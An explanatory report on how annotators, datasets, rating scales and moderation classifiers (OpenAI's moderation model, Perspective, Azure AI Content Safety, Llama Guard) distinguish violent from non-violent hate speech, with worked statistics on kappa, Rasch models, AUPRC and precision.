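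Kirk and colleagues told annotators to apply the guidelines even when they personally disagreed, as a platform wants its moderators to do. The guidelines are detailed but still leave room for judgement. They define incitement to include justifying harm to women, and prejudiced discussion to include justifying the mistreatment of individual women. They give a comment blaming rape victims for their clothes as an example of prejudiced discussion, which counts as non-violent. An annotator who thought the comment excused rape could reasonably have called it incitement.

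Annotators also saw each comment without the thread around it. Two of the researchers later reviewed 100 comments that all ten of the best competition entries had got wrong, and concluded that the human label was wrong in 24 cases. They considered nine of those 24 grey areas, where the right label depended on missing context or on how one read the guidelines. The third Kosovo comment would have been just as hard for these annotators, because it looks like a territorial claim until one reads the comment before it.

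Experts can get this distinction wrong too. For *ETHOS*, Mollas, Chrysopoulou and colleagues (2020) hired crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and screened them with questions that had known answers. One question was about a comment calling [GROUP] "lower class pigs". The answer key listed the comment as inciting violence, but the explanation next to it read "It spreads hatred, but not violence". The researchers corrected the key after a trial run with the crowdworkers.

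How a team counts votes can affect the labels as much as its definition does. About five people judged each ETHOS comment, but only those who called it hate speech were asked whether it incited violence. The violence score is the share of that smaller group who said yes, and a comment counts as violent if it scores at least 0.5. If three of five annotators call a comment hateful and two of those three say it incites violence, it scores 0.67 and counts as violent, even though those two are a minority of the five.

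### Measuring agreement

If annotators often disagree, either the definition is unclear or they are not applying it carefully. The obvious measure is the share of posts on which they agree, but two people who labelled posts by tossing coins would agree on half of them. Researchers therefore usually report a statistic that corrects for chance. The best known is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

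Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. Fleiss's kappa extends this to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with missing labels.

Suppose two annotators each recognise 90% of violent posts and 90% of non-violent ones, and make their mistakes independently. They label 1,000 hateful posts from a source where half are violent, then 1,000 from a source where only 2% are.

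| | 500 of 1,000 posts are violent | 20 of 1,000 posts are violent |
|---|---|---|
| Both say violent | 410 | 26 |
| Both say non-violent | 410 | 794 |
| They disagree | 180 | 180 |
| Observed agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 79.5% |
| **Kappa** | **0.64** | **0.12** |

In the first set, each annotator labels half the posts "violent", so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64. In the second, each labels 116 of 1,000 posts "violent". Two annotators using the label at that rate would agree on nearly 80% of posts by chance, so the observed 82% is only slightly higher.

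Most readers would call the first kappa respectable and the second very poor, even though the annotators are equally skilled in both sets and use the same definition. The low kappa does reflect a real problem for training a classifier on the second set, because many of the labels are wrong. Of the 116 posts that one annotator marks as violent in that set, the other marks only 26, and only about 16 of those 26 are violent. But the low kappa doesn't show that the definition is worse, so it's misleading to compare kappas from datasets with very different shares of violent posts.

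Kappa is also unstable when a class is tiny. If a sample of 100 posts contains two violent ones and both annotators find them, kappa is 1. If one annotator misses one, kappa drops to 0.66.

In 1993 the statisticians Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed an adjusted kappa that treats chance agreement as 50% no matter how rare the class is. It gives 0.64 for both sets above, which is fair to the annotators but hides how unreliable the violent labels are in the second set. It seems best to report kappa with the raw counts for the violent class, so readers can see both problems.

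### Six datasets, six violent classes

Several public datasets besides the sexism data and ETHOS have a separate class for something like violent hate speech. For *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*, Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2022) had at least three annotators label each of 27,665 Gab posts, separating calls for violence from assaults on human dignity. For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected tweets from the accounts of American hate groups, filtered out the openly hateful ones, and sorted the remaining coded or indirect hate. For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to write their own posts to try to fool a classifier.

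Vio-Lens is a dataset of Bangla YouTube comments on nine violent incidents in Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. Two competition entries, *Mavericks at BLP-2023 Task 1* (2023) and *BanglaNLP at BLP-2023 Task 1* (2023), describe it.

The table compares the six. The agreement figures are Fleiss's kappa for ETHOS and Latent Hatred and Krippendorff's alpha for Learning from the Worst. A dash marks a missing figure.

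| Dataset | Size and source | What the violent class covers | Its share | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab Hate Corpus | 27,665 Gab posts | Calls for violence against a group | – (hate of both kinds is about 9% of posts) | – |
| ETHOS | 998 YouTube and Reddit comments, 433 of them labelled in detail as hate speech | Inciting violence, meaning physical force used to injure, abuse, damage or destroy | About a third of hateful comments | 0.87 for violence |
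| Latent Hatred | 6,346 implicitly hateful posts, mostly tweets | Incitement: flaunting the in-group's power or praising hate groups. Threats: commitment to a target's pain, loss or loss of rights | Incitement 20%, threats 10.5% | 0.61, later 0.55, across all categories |
| Learning from the Worst | 41,255 invented entries, 22,262 of them hateful | Intending, supporting or encouraging harm to a group or its identified members | 4% of hateful entries that have a type label | 0.82, 0.55 and 0.52 in successive rounds, across all labels |
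| SemEval-2023 sexism task | 20,000 Reddit and Gab comments, 4,854 of them sexist | Threats, plans and incitement to harm women, including sexual harm and harm to privacy | 9% of sexist comments | – |
| Vio-Lens | 6,046 Bangla YouTube comments | Direct violence, such as a demand to burn someone to death in public | About 15% of comments | – |

These shares are weak evidence of how common violent hate speech is online, because most of the researchers chose their posts to get enough of each kind. ElSherief and colleagues first found only 57 threats among 4,153 implicitly hateful tweets, about 1%. They then used a classifier to find likely candidates and borrowed posts from other datasets, which brought the number of threats to 666. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote 376 threatening entries in the second round, the first in which they recorded the type of hate, but only 82 in the fourth.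 By then they were modelling their entries on real hate forums and looking for subtler material. In ETHOS, 43% of attacks on religion incite violence, compared with 21% of attacks on race, but each figure is based on about 80 comments picked to balance the dataset.

The Gab Hate Corpus is a random sample of posts, though from a network with far more hate speech than most. Researchers who use it don't always separate its two kinds of hate, calls for violence and "human degradation". *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, a 2020 paper on the corpus, merged them into one hate label, which covered 2,027 of the 24,353 posts used for training. A classifier trained on the merged label could not learn the distinction the annotators had made.

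ETHOS has the best agreement on violence, and its annotators agreed slightly more about whether a comment incited violence (0.87) than about whether it was hate speech (0.81). This is plausible because physical force is a more concrete idea than hate, and it fits OpenAI's belief that finer categories reduce disagreement. In *Annotating for Hate Speech*, Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020) argued that annotators should answer a series of narrower questions instead of judging "hate speech" directly, because people have different thresholds for it. Agreement did appear to rise when annotators did this in a pilot on newspaper comments from Malta.

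The ETHOS figure probably overstates agreement. People who didn't consider a comment hateful never answered the violence question, which excluded some of those most likely to disagree. About a third of the comments were violent, so kappa also wasn't lowered by the class being rare. The 0.82 from *Learning from the Worst* needs similar caution because annotators checked a label somebody had already proposed, which is easier to agree on than choosing one themselves.

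### One sentence, different labels

The definitions differ enough that the same sentence can be labelled violent in one dataset and non-violent in another. In the table below, the two Latent Hatred labels and the ETHOS label for the pigs comment are the researchers' own. The other labels follow from the published definitions.

| Post | Violent | Non-violent |
|---|---|---|
| A demand to end all non-white immigration | Latent Hatred: a threat, because it would take away rights | ETHOS: no physical force |
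| Praise for Hitler, with a promise that Germans will rise again | Latent Hatred: incitement | Learning from the Worst: support for hateful entities |
| "Women who turn men down should have their private photos leaked" | SemEval task: a threat to privacy | ETHOS: no physical force |
| "[GROUP] are lower class pigs" | Vio-Lens: passive violence | ETHOS: hatred without incitement |

Latent Hatred uses the broadest labels for violent speech. ElSherief and colleagues removed explicit material before annotators chose between incitement and threats, so those annotators would rarely have seen a plain "kill all [GROUP]". The posts in those two classes are mostly closer to what Meta would classify as a call for exclusion or praise for a dangerous organisation. They are worth studying, but a classifier trained on them could learn to label a post about immigration policy as a threat.

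The "passive violence" and "direct violence" classes in Vio-Lens don't match non-violent and violent hate speech. Passive violence includes derogatory and abusive language about people or communities, so many comments in it don't mention violence. But it also includes a comment that translates roughly as "If you steal votes, you will be killed". This could be a threat or a gloomy prediction about elections, and under Meta's rules a conditional threat still counts as a threat. A comment can be labelled direct violence without attacking anyone for a protected characteristic. For example, the demand to burn someone in public appears to be about punishing a criminal.

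Even the definitions that look most alike differ on how to classify support for violence. Vidgen and colleagues count support for harming a group as threatening language, but put praise for hateful acts and events in a separate class. "Whoever attacked that [GROUP] temple was a hero" could fit either class. Anyone who combines these datasets needs to relabel at least the borderline posts, because matching the class names is not enough.

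### Ten questions and one scale

In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) placed each post on a continuous scale, which can show that one post is slightly worse than another in cases where a choice between two labels can't. For their Measuring Hate Speech project, they collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and recruited 11,143 American crowdworkers to rate them.

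*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) lists the ten questions annotators answered about each comment. They rated its sentiment and how disrespectful, insulting, humiliating or dehumanising it was. They also said whether it attacked or defended a group, whether it presented the group as inferior, whether it called for violence, whether it supported genocide, and whether it was hate speech. All but the last question had five possible answers.

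A Rasch model, a statistical tool from educational testing, combines the answers. In an exam, a pupil's chance of getting a question right depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the comment takes the place of the pupil, and more hateful comments "pass" more questions. If each question had only a yes or no answer, the model would be:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ − α

- **p** is the probability that the annotator answers yes.
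- **θ** is how hateful the comment is, which is what the researchers want to know.
- **δ** is the difficulty of the question, meaning how hateful a comment must be before annotators tend to say yes.
- **α** is the annotator's severity. As with a severe examiner, a high value means that the annotator is harder to convince.

In an example with invented values, a comment has θ = 2 and the violence question has a difficulty of 1. For an average annotator (α = 0), the right-hand side is 1, so the chance of a yes is 73%. For a severe annotator (α = 1.5), it is −0.5, and the chance falls to 38%. If the genocide question has a difficulty of 2.5, the average annotator says yes 38% of the time and the severe one 12%. The full model subtracts one more term for each step up the range of answers, because moving from "disagree" to "neutral" may be easier than moving from "agree" to "strongly agree".

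The model can separate how hateful a comment is from how lenient its annotators are only if different annotators rate some of the same comments. Each annotator therefore rated 20 ordinary comments, which others also rated, and six from a shared reference set. The researchers dropped annotators who answered too fast or too erratically, which left 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues began with eight theoretical levels, of which violence and genocide were the highest: supportive speech (−2), counterspeech (−1), neutral speech (0), bias (1), hostility (2), dehumanisation (3), violence (4) and genocide (5). Sachdeva and colleagues therefore expected a question such as the one on genocide to be among the most difficult, because only a very hateful comment should get a yes.

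The ratings support the idea of a scale of hatefulness better than they support the eight levels the researchers proposed. The scores had a reliability of 94%, which the researchers took to mean that the scale could distinguish five or six levels. Answers to the violence and genocide questions had a correlation of 0.93, the highest of any pair. Annotators seem to have treated a call to kill one member of a group as nearly the same as a call to kill all of them, or else the comments seldom contained one without the other.

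Using this scale to separate violent from non-violent speech has a more basic problem. In a Rasch model, two comments rated by the same annotators get the same score if their ratings add up to the same total, whichever questions the points came from. A comment full of slurs and contempt could therefore score the same as a calmly worded proposal to put [GROUP] to death, because the score measures how hateful a comment is overall and violence is only one part of that. A platform looking for calls for violence would do better to use the answers to the violence question, which the public dataset includes. Even those answers would not match the distinction exactly, because the project's definition of the violent level also covers emotional abuse intended to hurt people.

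### Bahador's six points

Babak Bahador's scale in *Classifying and Identifying the Intensity of Hate Speech* (2020) is much simpler. It ranks speech on six levels by how strongly it advocates deadly violence, and needs no statistical model. The Media Peace Project's *The Model* groups the six levels into three broader categories.

| Rank | Kind of speech | Category | Nearest level in Measuring Hate Speech |
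|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Death | Violence and incitement | Genocide |
| 5 | Violence | Violence and incitement | Violence |
| 4 | Dehumanising and demonising | Dehumanisation and demonisation | Dehumanisation |
| 3 | Negative characteristics | Early warning | Hostility |
| 2 | Negative actions | Early warning | Bias or hostility |
| 1 | Disagreement | Early warning | Neutral or bias |

Bahador's line between violent and non-violent speech falls between ranks 4 and 5. The project normally classes the bottom half of the scale as early warning speech, which often precedes hate speech, rather than as hate speech itself. "[GROUP] are dishonest" describes a negative characteristic, so it would be a warning sign at rank 3, although most platforms with a hate speech rule would at least consider removing it. "[GROUP] cheat their customers" describes an action, so it would be at rank 2. Meta relies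 on a similar distinction when it lets users describe a protected group's actions but not its characteristics.

The ranks in Bahador's scale show only the order of severity. Rank 6 is not twice as bad as rank 3, and the step from disagreement to negative actions may be much smaller than the step from dehumanisation to violence. The Rasch scale is meant to solve this by making equal distances represent equal differences in hatefulness. Bahador's scale is easier to apply, and a peace worker listening to local radio could start using it the same day.

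Both scales rank dehumanisation just below violence, which reflects a theory about how societies move towards mass killing. Neither project measured harm to set that order, and either scale might rank a dangerous rumour about machetes below a comparison of people to vermin.

### What to do with disagreement

Majority voting can mislabel coded threats because it treats the annotator who disagrees as having missed the one right label. If three annotators read "[GROUP] need another 1962" and only one knows about the massacre that year, a majority vote records the post as harmless and discards the only informed opinion. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, as when Croatian-speaking reviewers made about 40 decisions on the Knin cartoon and found no violation every time.

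Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues make a similar statistical point, that annotators can agree reliably on a biased judgement. Their model requires each annotator to be consistent, so that their severity fairly summarises how they rate, but different annotators don't have to give the same answers. This works well for someone who is strict about everything. It can't help much with an otherwise average annotator who knows about 1962, because one severity value can't represent knowledge of a particular town.

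Other researchers keep each annotator's labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes a model that predicts each annotator's labels separately and was tested partly on the Gab Hate Corpus. The corpus has 86,529 labels from 18 annotators, but most posts received only about three, and some people labelled far more than others. Calls for violence are rare, so a model has very few examples from which to learn how any one person labels them. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) uses the same corpus to build systems that preserve several points of view, and *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) treats the amount of disagreement itself as something to predict.

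For a platform, some of this disagreement is error. Under Meta's rules, for example, wishing an earthquake on [GROUP] is not a violent threat, so a moderator who sincerely labels it one has still misapplied the rules. Disagreement is more informative when a post depends on context or leaves out who would do the harm. A sensible compromise is to keep the individual votes and send posts with a split vote on violence to someone who knows the place and the language. This would not have helped with the Knin cartoon, but it would catch some posts that a majority vote misses.

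### Language models as annotators

Human annotation is slow, expensive and unpleasant, which makes language models an appealing alternative. In *When Words Wear Masks*, Singhal and Joshi (2026) tested four models (Llama 4 Scout, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Their dataset contains 3,296 hateful posts from X, each labelled by three trained annotators. One set of labels describes the speaker's apparent intent, such as threat and intimidation. The other describes the likely impact, with separate labels for incitement to violence (650 posts) and for stigmatisation and dehumanisation (863). A post can have several labels. Fleiss's kappa was 0.74 for intent and 0.79 for impact.

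The human labels alone show why threats and incitement need separating. Of the 445 posts labelled as threats, 370 were also labelled as incitement to violence. Another 280 posts were labelled as incitement but not as threats, presumably because they encouraged or justified violence that the writer didn't promise to commit.

The researchers gave the language models full definitions of every label, with either no examples or three. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. On the impact labels, the best language model reached 0.58, while a much smaller model trained on the dataset reached 0.83. Adding the three examples helped little and sometimes lowered the scores.

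The language models' main fault was applying too many labels. Human annotators gave a post fewer than two of the eight impact labels on average, while the models got between two and four of the eight decisions wrong. When Singhal and Joshi showed the models' choices to the original annotators, the annotators often disagreed. Excess labels matter especially for the violent class, because a model that applies nearly every label will mark many merely degrading posts as incitement.

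The comparison put the language models at a disadvantage, however. The smaller model had trained on nearly 2,000 posts labelled by the same three people, so it could learn labelling habits that the written definitions don't mention. The people who judged the language models' choices had also produced the labels that the models failed to match. The published error rates suggest that the language models were tested on only about 100 posts, and all four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, a definition and three examples were not enough to make these models label as this team did. A platform that wants to use a language model as an annotator should first compare it with trained people on posts labelled under the platform's own rules. It should also check the violent class separately, because a good average could hide poor results on a class that makes up only a few per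 cent of the data.

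## How classifiers are trained to tell them apart

A classifier learns from labelled examples to distinguish violent from non-violent hate speech. Its developers have to choose the labels and then find enough examples of each kind in text that is almost entirely harmless. Markov and colleagues explained how OpenAI did this for the moderation model it released in 2022. OpenAI replaced that model in 2024, but its design remains the best documented of its kind.

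### One score for all hate, another for threats

OpenAI's annotators sorted text about groups into threatening hate (H2), derogatory hate (H1) and acceptable text (H0), which has two varieties.

| Label | What it covers | Hate? | Threatening hate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2 | Hateful text that threatens or calls for violence | Yes | Yes |
| H1 | Derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | Yes | No |
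| H0.a | Neutral statements that mention a group | No | No |
| H0.b | Hateful words in an acceptable context, such as a quotation with commentary | No | No |

H1 is close to non-violent hate speech and H2 to violent hate speech. The labels are least clear for statements that agree with a threat. "Whoever said to kill all [GROUP] was right" supports a hateful statement, which suggests H1, but it also supports violence, which suggests H2.

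The model began as a small GPT model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, already trained on a large amount of text. OpenAI removed the layer that predicts the next word and attached eight small networks called heads. Each head uses the same internal representation of the text to produce a score for one category. Five heads cover the broad categories of sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover the most severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, graphic violence and H2. Markov and colleagues found that the categories interfered with one another less with separate heads than with a single shared output layer.

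During training, an H2 text is a positive example for both the hate head and the H2 head, while an H1 text is positive for the hate head and negative for the H2 head. "Kill all [GROUP]" should therefore score high for both hate and H2, and "[GROUP] are dishonest" should score high for hate and low for H2. "I will kill you" should score high only for violence, and perhaps harassment.

There is no head for H1, so a platform has to infer non-violent hate speech from a high hate score and a low H2 score. This design helps with borderline posts. Suppose the model puts the probability that "death to [GROUP]" is hateful near 1, but the probability that it calls for violence at about 0.5. If the model had separate heads for H1 and H2, each might return about 0.5, and a platform with a threshold of 0.7 would miss the post. A head for all hate returns a score near 1, so the platform catches the post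 and only has to decide which kind of hate it is.

The disadvantage is that when the H2 head misses a threat that the hate head has caught, the platform wrongly infers that the threat is non-violent hate. Subtracting the H2 score from the hate score doesn't solve this. For a text that scores 0.95 for hate and 0.40 for H2, the difference of 0.55 is the probability of non-violent hate only if both scores are accurate probabilities, which this design doesn't guarantee.

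### Finding enough threats to learn from

Hateful text was so rare in what OpenAI's users typed that labelling a random sample would have wasted nearly all of the annotators' time. OpenAI instead used active learning, in which the current version of the model helps choose the texts that people label next. The process repeats in rounds:

1. OpenAI takes a large random sample of its traffic, masks personal information and has the current model score every text.
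2. It picks texts in three ways: at random, from those that score above a threshold in some category, and from those whose score is closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain.
3. It combines these texts and reweights them so that common sources don't swamp the rest. The weight grows with the square root of a source's size, so a source with 100 times as many texts gets only 10 times the weight.
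4. Annotators label the texts, and OpenAI trains a new model with them.

To test whether this was worth the effort, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, the model scored 500,000 texts, and the researchers chose about 2,000 of them to label. They then repeated the experiment with texts chosen at random. The counts below apply the published percentages to the 6,000 texts chosen over the three rounds.

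| | Random sampling | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hate of either kind | 0.17% (about 10 texts) | 3.09% (about 185 texts) |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% (about 2 texts) | 0.67% (about 40 texts) |
| Nothing objectionable | 96.57% | 59.54% |

Two threats are too few to train a model. At a rate of 0.03%, annotators would have had to read more than 130,000 randomly sampled texts to find 40 threats. That rate is rough because it seems to be based on about two texts, which may be why the paper's introduction gives the share of hateful prompts with threats as 0.017%.

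Active learning is best at finding more of what the model can already partly detect. A coded threat such as "[GROUP] need another 1962" would probably score close to zero, so annotators would not see it among the high-scoring or uncertain examples. It could enter the training data only through the random portion, where it would be one harmless-looking sentence among thousands. Even then, the annotator would need to know about the 1962 massacre to recognise the threat.

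### Checking labels and inventing examples

OpenAI also had auditors check the annotators' work. For each category, they rechecked ten texts that annotators had marked as violations, which can reveal false alarms, and ten that the model had scored above 50%, which can reveal misses. With randomly chosen texts, the auditors would have agreed with the annotators almost every time, simply because most texts are harmless. OpenAI then calculated an F1 score for the annotators, treating the auditors' labels as correct. Separate scores for each category matter for H2 because an annotator could be excellent at labeling hate in general and still misjudge threats.

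To check its labels, OpenAI split its training data in half, trained a model on each half and had each model score the other half. OpenAI flagged texts where the model's score conflicted with the label, and people then audited a sample of the flagged texts. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged texts.

OpenAI generated some of the training texts instead of collecting them. For the rarest categories, researchers gave GPT-3 a few real violations as examples and sent the texts it produced to annotators. They also built 69,000 synthetic examples, many from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", with either a group or an object as the subject. They labeled insults hateful when the subject was a group and safe when it was an object, such as a blanket. An earlier version of the model had treated some groups' names as hateful in themselves, and these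 pairs were meant to correct that.

Markov and colleagues also used GPT-3 to generate twice as many synthetic texts as they had real, labelled ones. They took each label from the instructions given to GPT-3, without asking a person to check it. Adding these noisy texts made the model worse.

### What production data added

Markov and colleagues measured each model by its AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it is roughly the average precision as recall goes from 0% to 100%, so it measures how well the model ranks texts without depending on any single threshold.

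Suppose a test set contains two threats, and the model ranks them first and third. A threshold that flags only the first text has 100% precision and 50% recall, while a lower one that flags the first three has 67% precision and 100% recall. Averaging the two precisions gives 0.83, which is one standard way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the same as the share of threats in the test set. A score of 0.5 is therefore poor when half the texts are threats and very good when one in a thousand is.

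The figures below are for models tested on text from OpenAI's own traffic.

| Training data | AUPRC for all hate | AUPRC for threatening hate |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.393 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.570 |
| The same, plus 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's traffic | 0.843 | 0.851 |

OpenAI added fewer production examples than synthetic ones, but the production examples raised both scores more. Public datasets consist largely of short texts from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia, whereas OpenAI's users typed much longer prompts. Because of this mismatch, the model learned some odd patterns, such as giving high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, probably because so many of its hateful examples were tweets.

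Before they had production labels, Markov and colleagues tried to close this gap with domain adversarial training. They added a component called a critic, which gives each text a number based on the model's internal representation of it. The critic learns to make its average number for public texts as different as possible from its average for production texts. Meanwhile, the rest of the model learns to minimise

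classification error + 0.01 × | average for public texts − average for production texts |

The model has to classify texts correctly using features that look alike in public and production data. The method needs production texts, but they don't have to be labelled. When only the public data had labels, the method raised the AUPRC for threatening hate from 0.393 to 0.643, but for all hate only from 0.417 to 0.491. When labelled production data was added, the method barely improved the score for threatening hate (0.854 with it, 0.851 without), and the score for all hate fell slightly.

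Surprisingly, the final model did as well on threatening hate as on hate in general, even though rarer categories usually have a lower AUPRC. Calls to kill may have a more distinctive vocabulary than insults. The makeup of the test set may also have raised the score. It contained about 5,500 texts, and a random sample of that size would include only one or two threats. OpenAI presumably selected texts in a way that included more, in which case the AUPRC overstates the share of the model's flags that would be correct in live traffic.

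### What rarity does to precision

To see how rarity affects detection, suppose a hate detector and a threatening-hate detector each catch 90% of the violations in their category and wrongly flag 0.1% of everything else. These rates are invented, but the shares of hate and threatening hate come from OpenAI's random sample.

| In a million texts | All hate (0.17%) | Threatening hate (0.03%) |
|---|---|---|
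| Violations | 1,700 | 300 |
| Violations flagged | 1,530 | 270 |
| Other texts flagged | 998 | 1,000 |
| **Precision** | **61%** | **21%** |

The general formula is

precision = (recall × share) / (recall × share + false-positive rate × (1 − share))

Both detectors produce about 1,000 false alarms, but there are far fewer real cases for the threat detector to find, so its precision is lower. To match the hate detector's 61% precision, it would have to reduce its false alarms from one text in 1,000 to about one in 5,700.

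A precision of 21% is far too low for a system that closes accounts automatically. It is quite good when a human reviews the flagged texts, because about one in five is a real threat, compared with one in 3,300 in the raw traffic. Precision also counts all false alarms equally, although mistaking a crime novel for a threat is worse than mistaking "[GROUP] are vermin" for one. The platform might remove the second text anyway, so the error mainly affects what the user is accused of.

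If the two detectors make their mistakes independently, the hate detector will catch 27 of the 30 threats that the threat detector misses, and the platform will file them as non-violent hate.

### Designs in use in 2025 and 2026

Current systems divide hate and violence in several ways. The table shows the labels that each system's published definitions imply, but the actual classifier may return different ones.

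| System | Output | "Kill all [GROUP]" | "[GROUP] are rats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | A score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories | Hate and threatening hate | Hate |
| Perspective | A score for each of several attributes | Identity attack and threat | Identity attack |
| Azure AI Content Safety | A severity from 0 to 7 in each of four harm categories | Hate at 6 or 7, plus a violence rating | Hate at about 5 |
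| Llama Guard 4 | "Safe" or "unsafe", with a list of categories | Violent crimes, and probably hate | Hate |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | A verdict under a policy that the developer writes | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy |

**OpenAI's moderation endpoint** succeeds the 2022 model and keeps its basic structure. The current model dates from September 2024 and is based on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). OpenAI still documents it for use alongside GPT-6.2. It has a category for hate and another, "hate/threatening", for hateful content that also includes "violence or serious harm towards the targeted group". Harassment now also has a threatening subcategory, which covers attacks on any target. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, abuse aimed at a group such as chess players counts as harassment rather than hate.

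A text that is both hateful and threatening should therefore trigger both hate categories, while non-violent hate triggers only the first. The threatening category is broader than violent hate speech because it includes "serious harm". It might cover "I hope an earthquake buries [GROUP]", which Meta treats as hateful conduct and not as a threat.

The scores also don't have to be consistent with one another. In the guide's sample output, a frame from a war film scores 0.0022 for threatening harassment but 0.0012 for harassment as a whole, although anything in the narrower category should also belong to the broader one. Both scores are far too low to matter here, but a developer who subtracts one score from the other to find non-violent hate could get a negative number. OpenAI also warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model, so rules based on particular scores may need recalibrating.

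It isn't clear that the newer model is better at this distinction in English. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an AUPRC of 0.790 for hate and 0.711 for threatening hate on public test data. Markov and colleagues reported 0.797 and 0.727 for the old model on what appears to be the same test set. The score for violence, by contrast, rose from 0.737 to 0.875. The comparison may be unfair to the new model, because the test labels follow the 2022 definitions. OpenAI says the biggest gains were in other languages, which made up only about 4% of the old test set.

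Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity and for narrower attributes. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists identity attack and threat among them. Perspective has no attribute for threats against a protected group, so a developer has to look for comments that score high on both identity attack and threat. Non-violent hate would score high on identity attack and low on threat.

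Two separate scores can't show whether the threat and the hatred have the same target. "[GROUP] are crooks, and I'll break my brother's nose if he hires one" attacks a group and threatens the speaker's brother, so it should score high on both attributes even though the threat isn't aimed at the group. OpenAI's definition excludes this sentence because the harm must be towards the targeted group, but the classifier may not have learned that rule.

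*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw defines each Perspective attribute in a single sentence and doesn't explain how the attributes relate to one another. A developer therefore can't tell from the definitions whether a plain threat to kill [GROUP] should also count as an identity attack.

Jigsaw also adjusts the scores as though half of all comments were toxic. If a score of 0.9 were an accurate probability under that assumption, the same evidence would imply a probability of only about 1.5% for a kind of content that makes up 0.17% of real traffic. The score is still useful for ranking comments, but a developer who reads 0.9 as "90% likely to be hate" will greatly overestimate the probability.

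Perspective's scores also changed over time, as Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a full record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite Pozzobon and others, who rescored a well-known collection of prompts in 2023 with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. A threshold that a platform had chosen for threats could therefore have stopped working without anyone being told. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a threat at the end of a long post would not have affected its score.

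None of this can be fixed now, because Jigsaw is shutting Perspective down. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and nobody will be able to rerun the measurements in those papers after it closes. The same researchers have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that others can still study how it behaved.

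Microsoft's **Azure AI Content Safety** rates how severe a text is in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes eight levels of hate. Level 4 covers insults, such as calling a whole group ugly, and level 5 covers dehumanisation. Level 6 covers appeals to act against a group, such as a demand to send one to the gas chambers. The level 7 example praises past mass murder and calls for more. Developers can also choose a shorter scale that merges neighbouring levels, grouping insults with dehumanisation but keeping both separate from calls for violence.

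Severity levels only partly separate violent from non-violent hate speech. Microsoft's guidance for its AI development platform names the four levels of the shorter scale safe, low, medium and high. It places dehumanisation at medium and calls for violence against a group at high. However, high also includes glorifying Nazi symbols and claiming superiority to justify segregation or exclusion, neither of which needs to mention violence. A developer who blocks only high-severity hate will therefore block some non-violent speech along with calls to kill, but allow "[GROUP] are rats".

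Like the Rasch score in the Measuring Hate Speech project, a single severity level mixes how bad a text is with what kind of text it is. Azure's violence rating supplies some of the missing information. A speech in favour of segregation should rate high for hate and low or zero for violence, and a call to kill [GROUP] should get high or at least substantial ratings for both. The top levels of the violence scale are mainly for terrorism and extremist propaganda, and ordinary threats fall around the middle, so "Someone should punch every [GROUP]" could reasonably get a high hate rating and a medium violence rating. As with Perspective, the two ratings can't show that the violence is aimed at the group.

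**Llama Guard 4** is an open model from Meta that checks users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Its categories separate hate from violence more sharply than the other systems do. In the definitions NVIDIA reproduces, the hate category covers text that demeans or dehumanises people for a protected characteristic, while encouraging genocide, murder or hate-motivated violence falls under violent crimes. The hate category is therefore close to a category for non-violent hate speech, which no other system with fixed categories has.

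Violent hate speech has no category of its own. "Kill all [GROUP]" clearly encourages a violent crime, and the model can list several categories, so it might return both violent crimes and hate. But the sentence doesn't literally demean anyone, so under a strict reading of the definitions the model would return only violent crimes, as it would for a text encouraging the murder of a business rival.

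Llama Guard's definitions list threats and intimidation under non-violent crimes, next to labour trafficking, so a message that says "I'm coming to kill every [GROUP] on this street" could be classed there, under violent crimes, under hate or under all three. The confusion probably arises because Meta designed the categories for chatbots, which might help someone commit a crime but seldom make threats themselves. Moderating users' posts is a somewhat different task. Another open model in NVIDIA's catalogue avoids the problem with separate categories for violence, hate, harassment and threats, though a developer still has to combine them.

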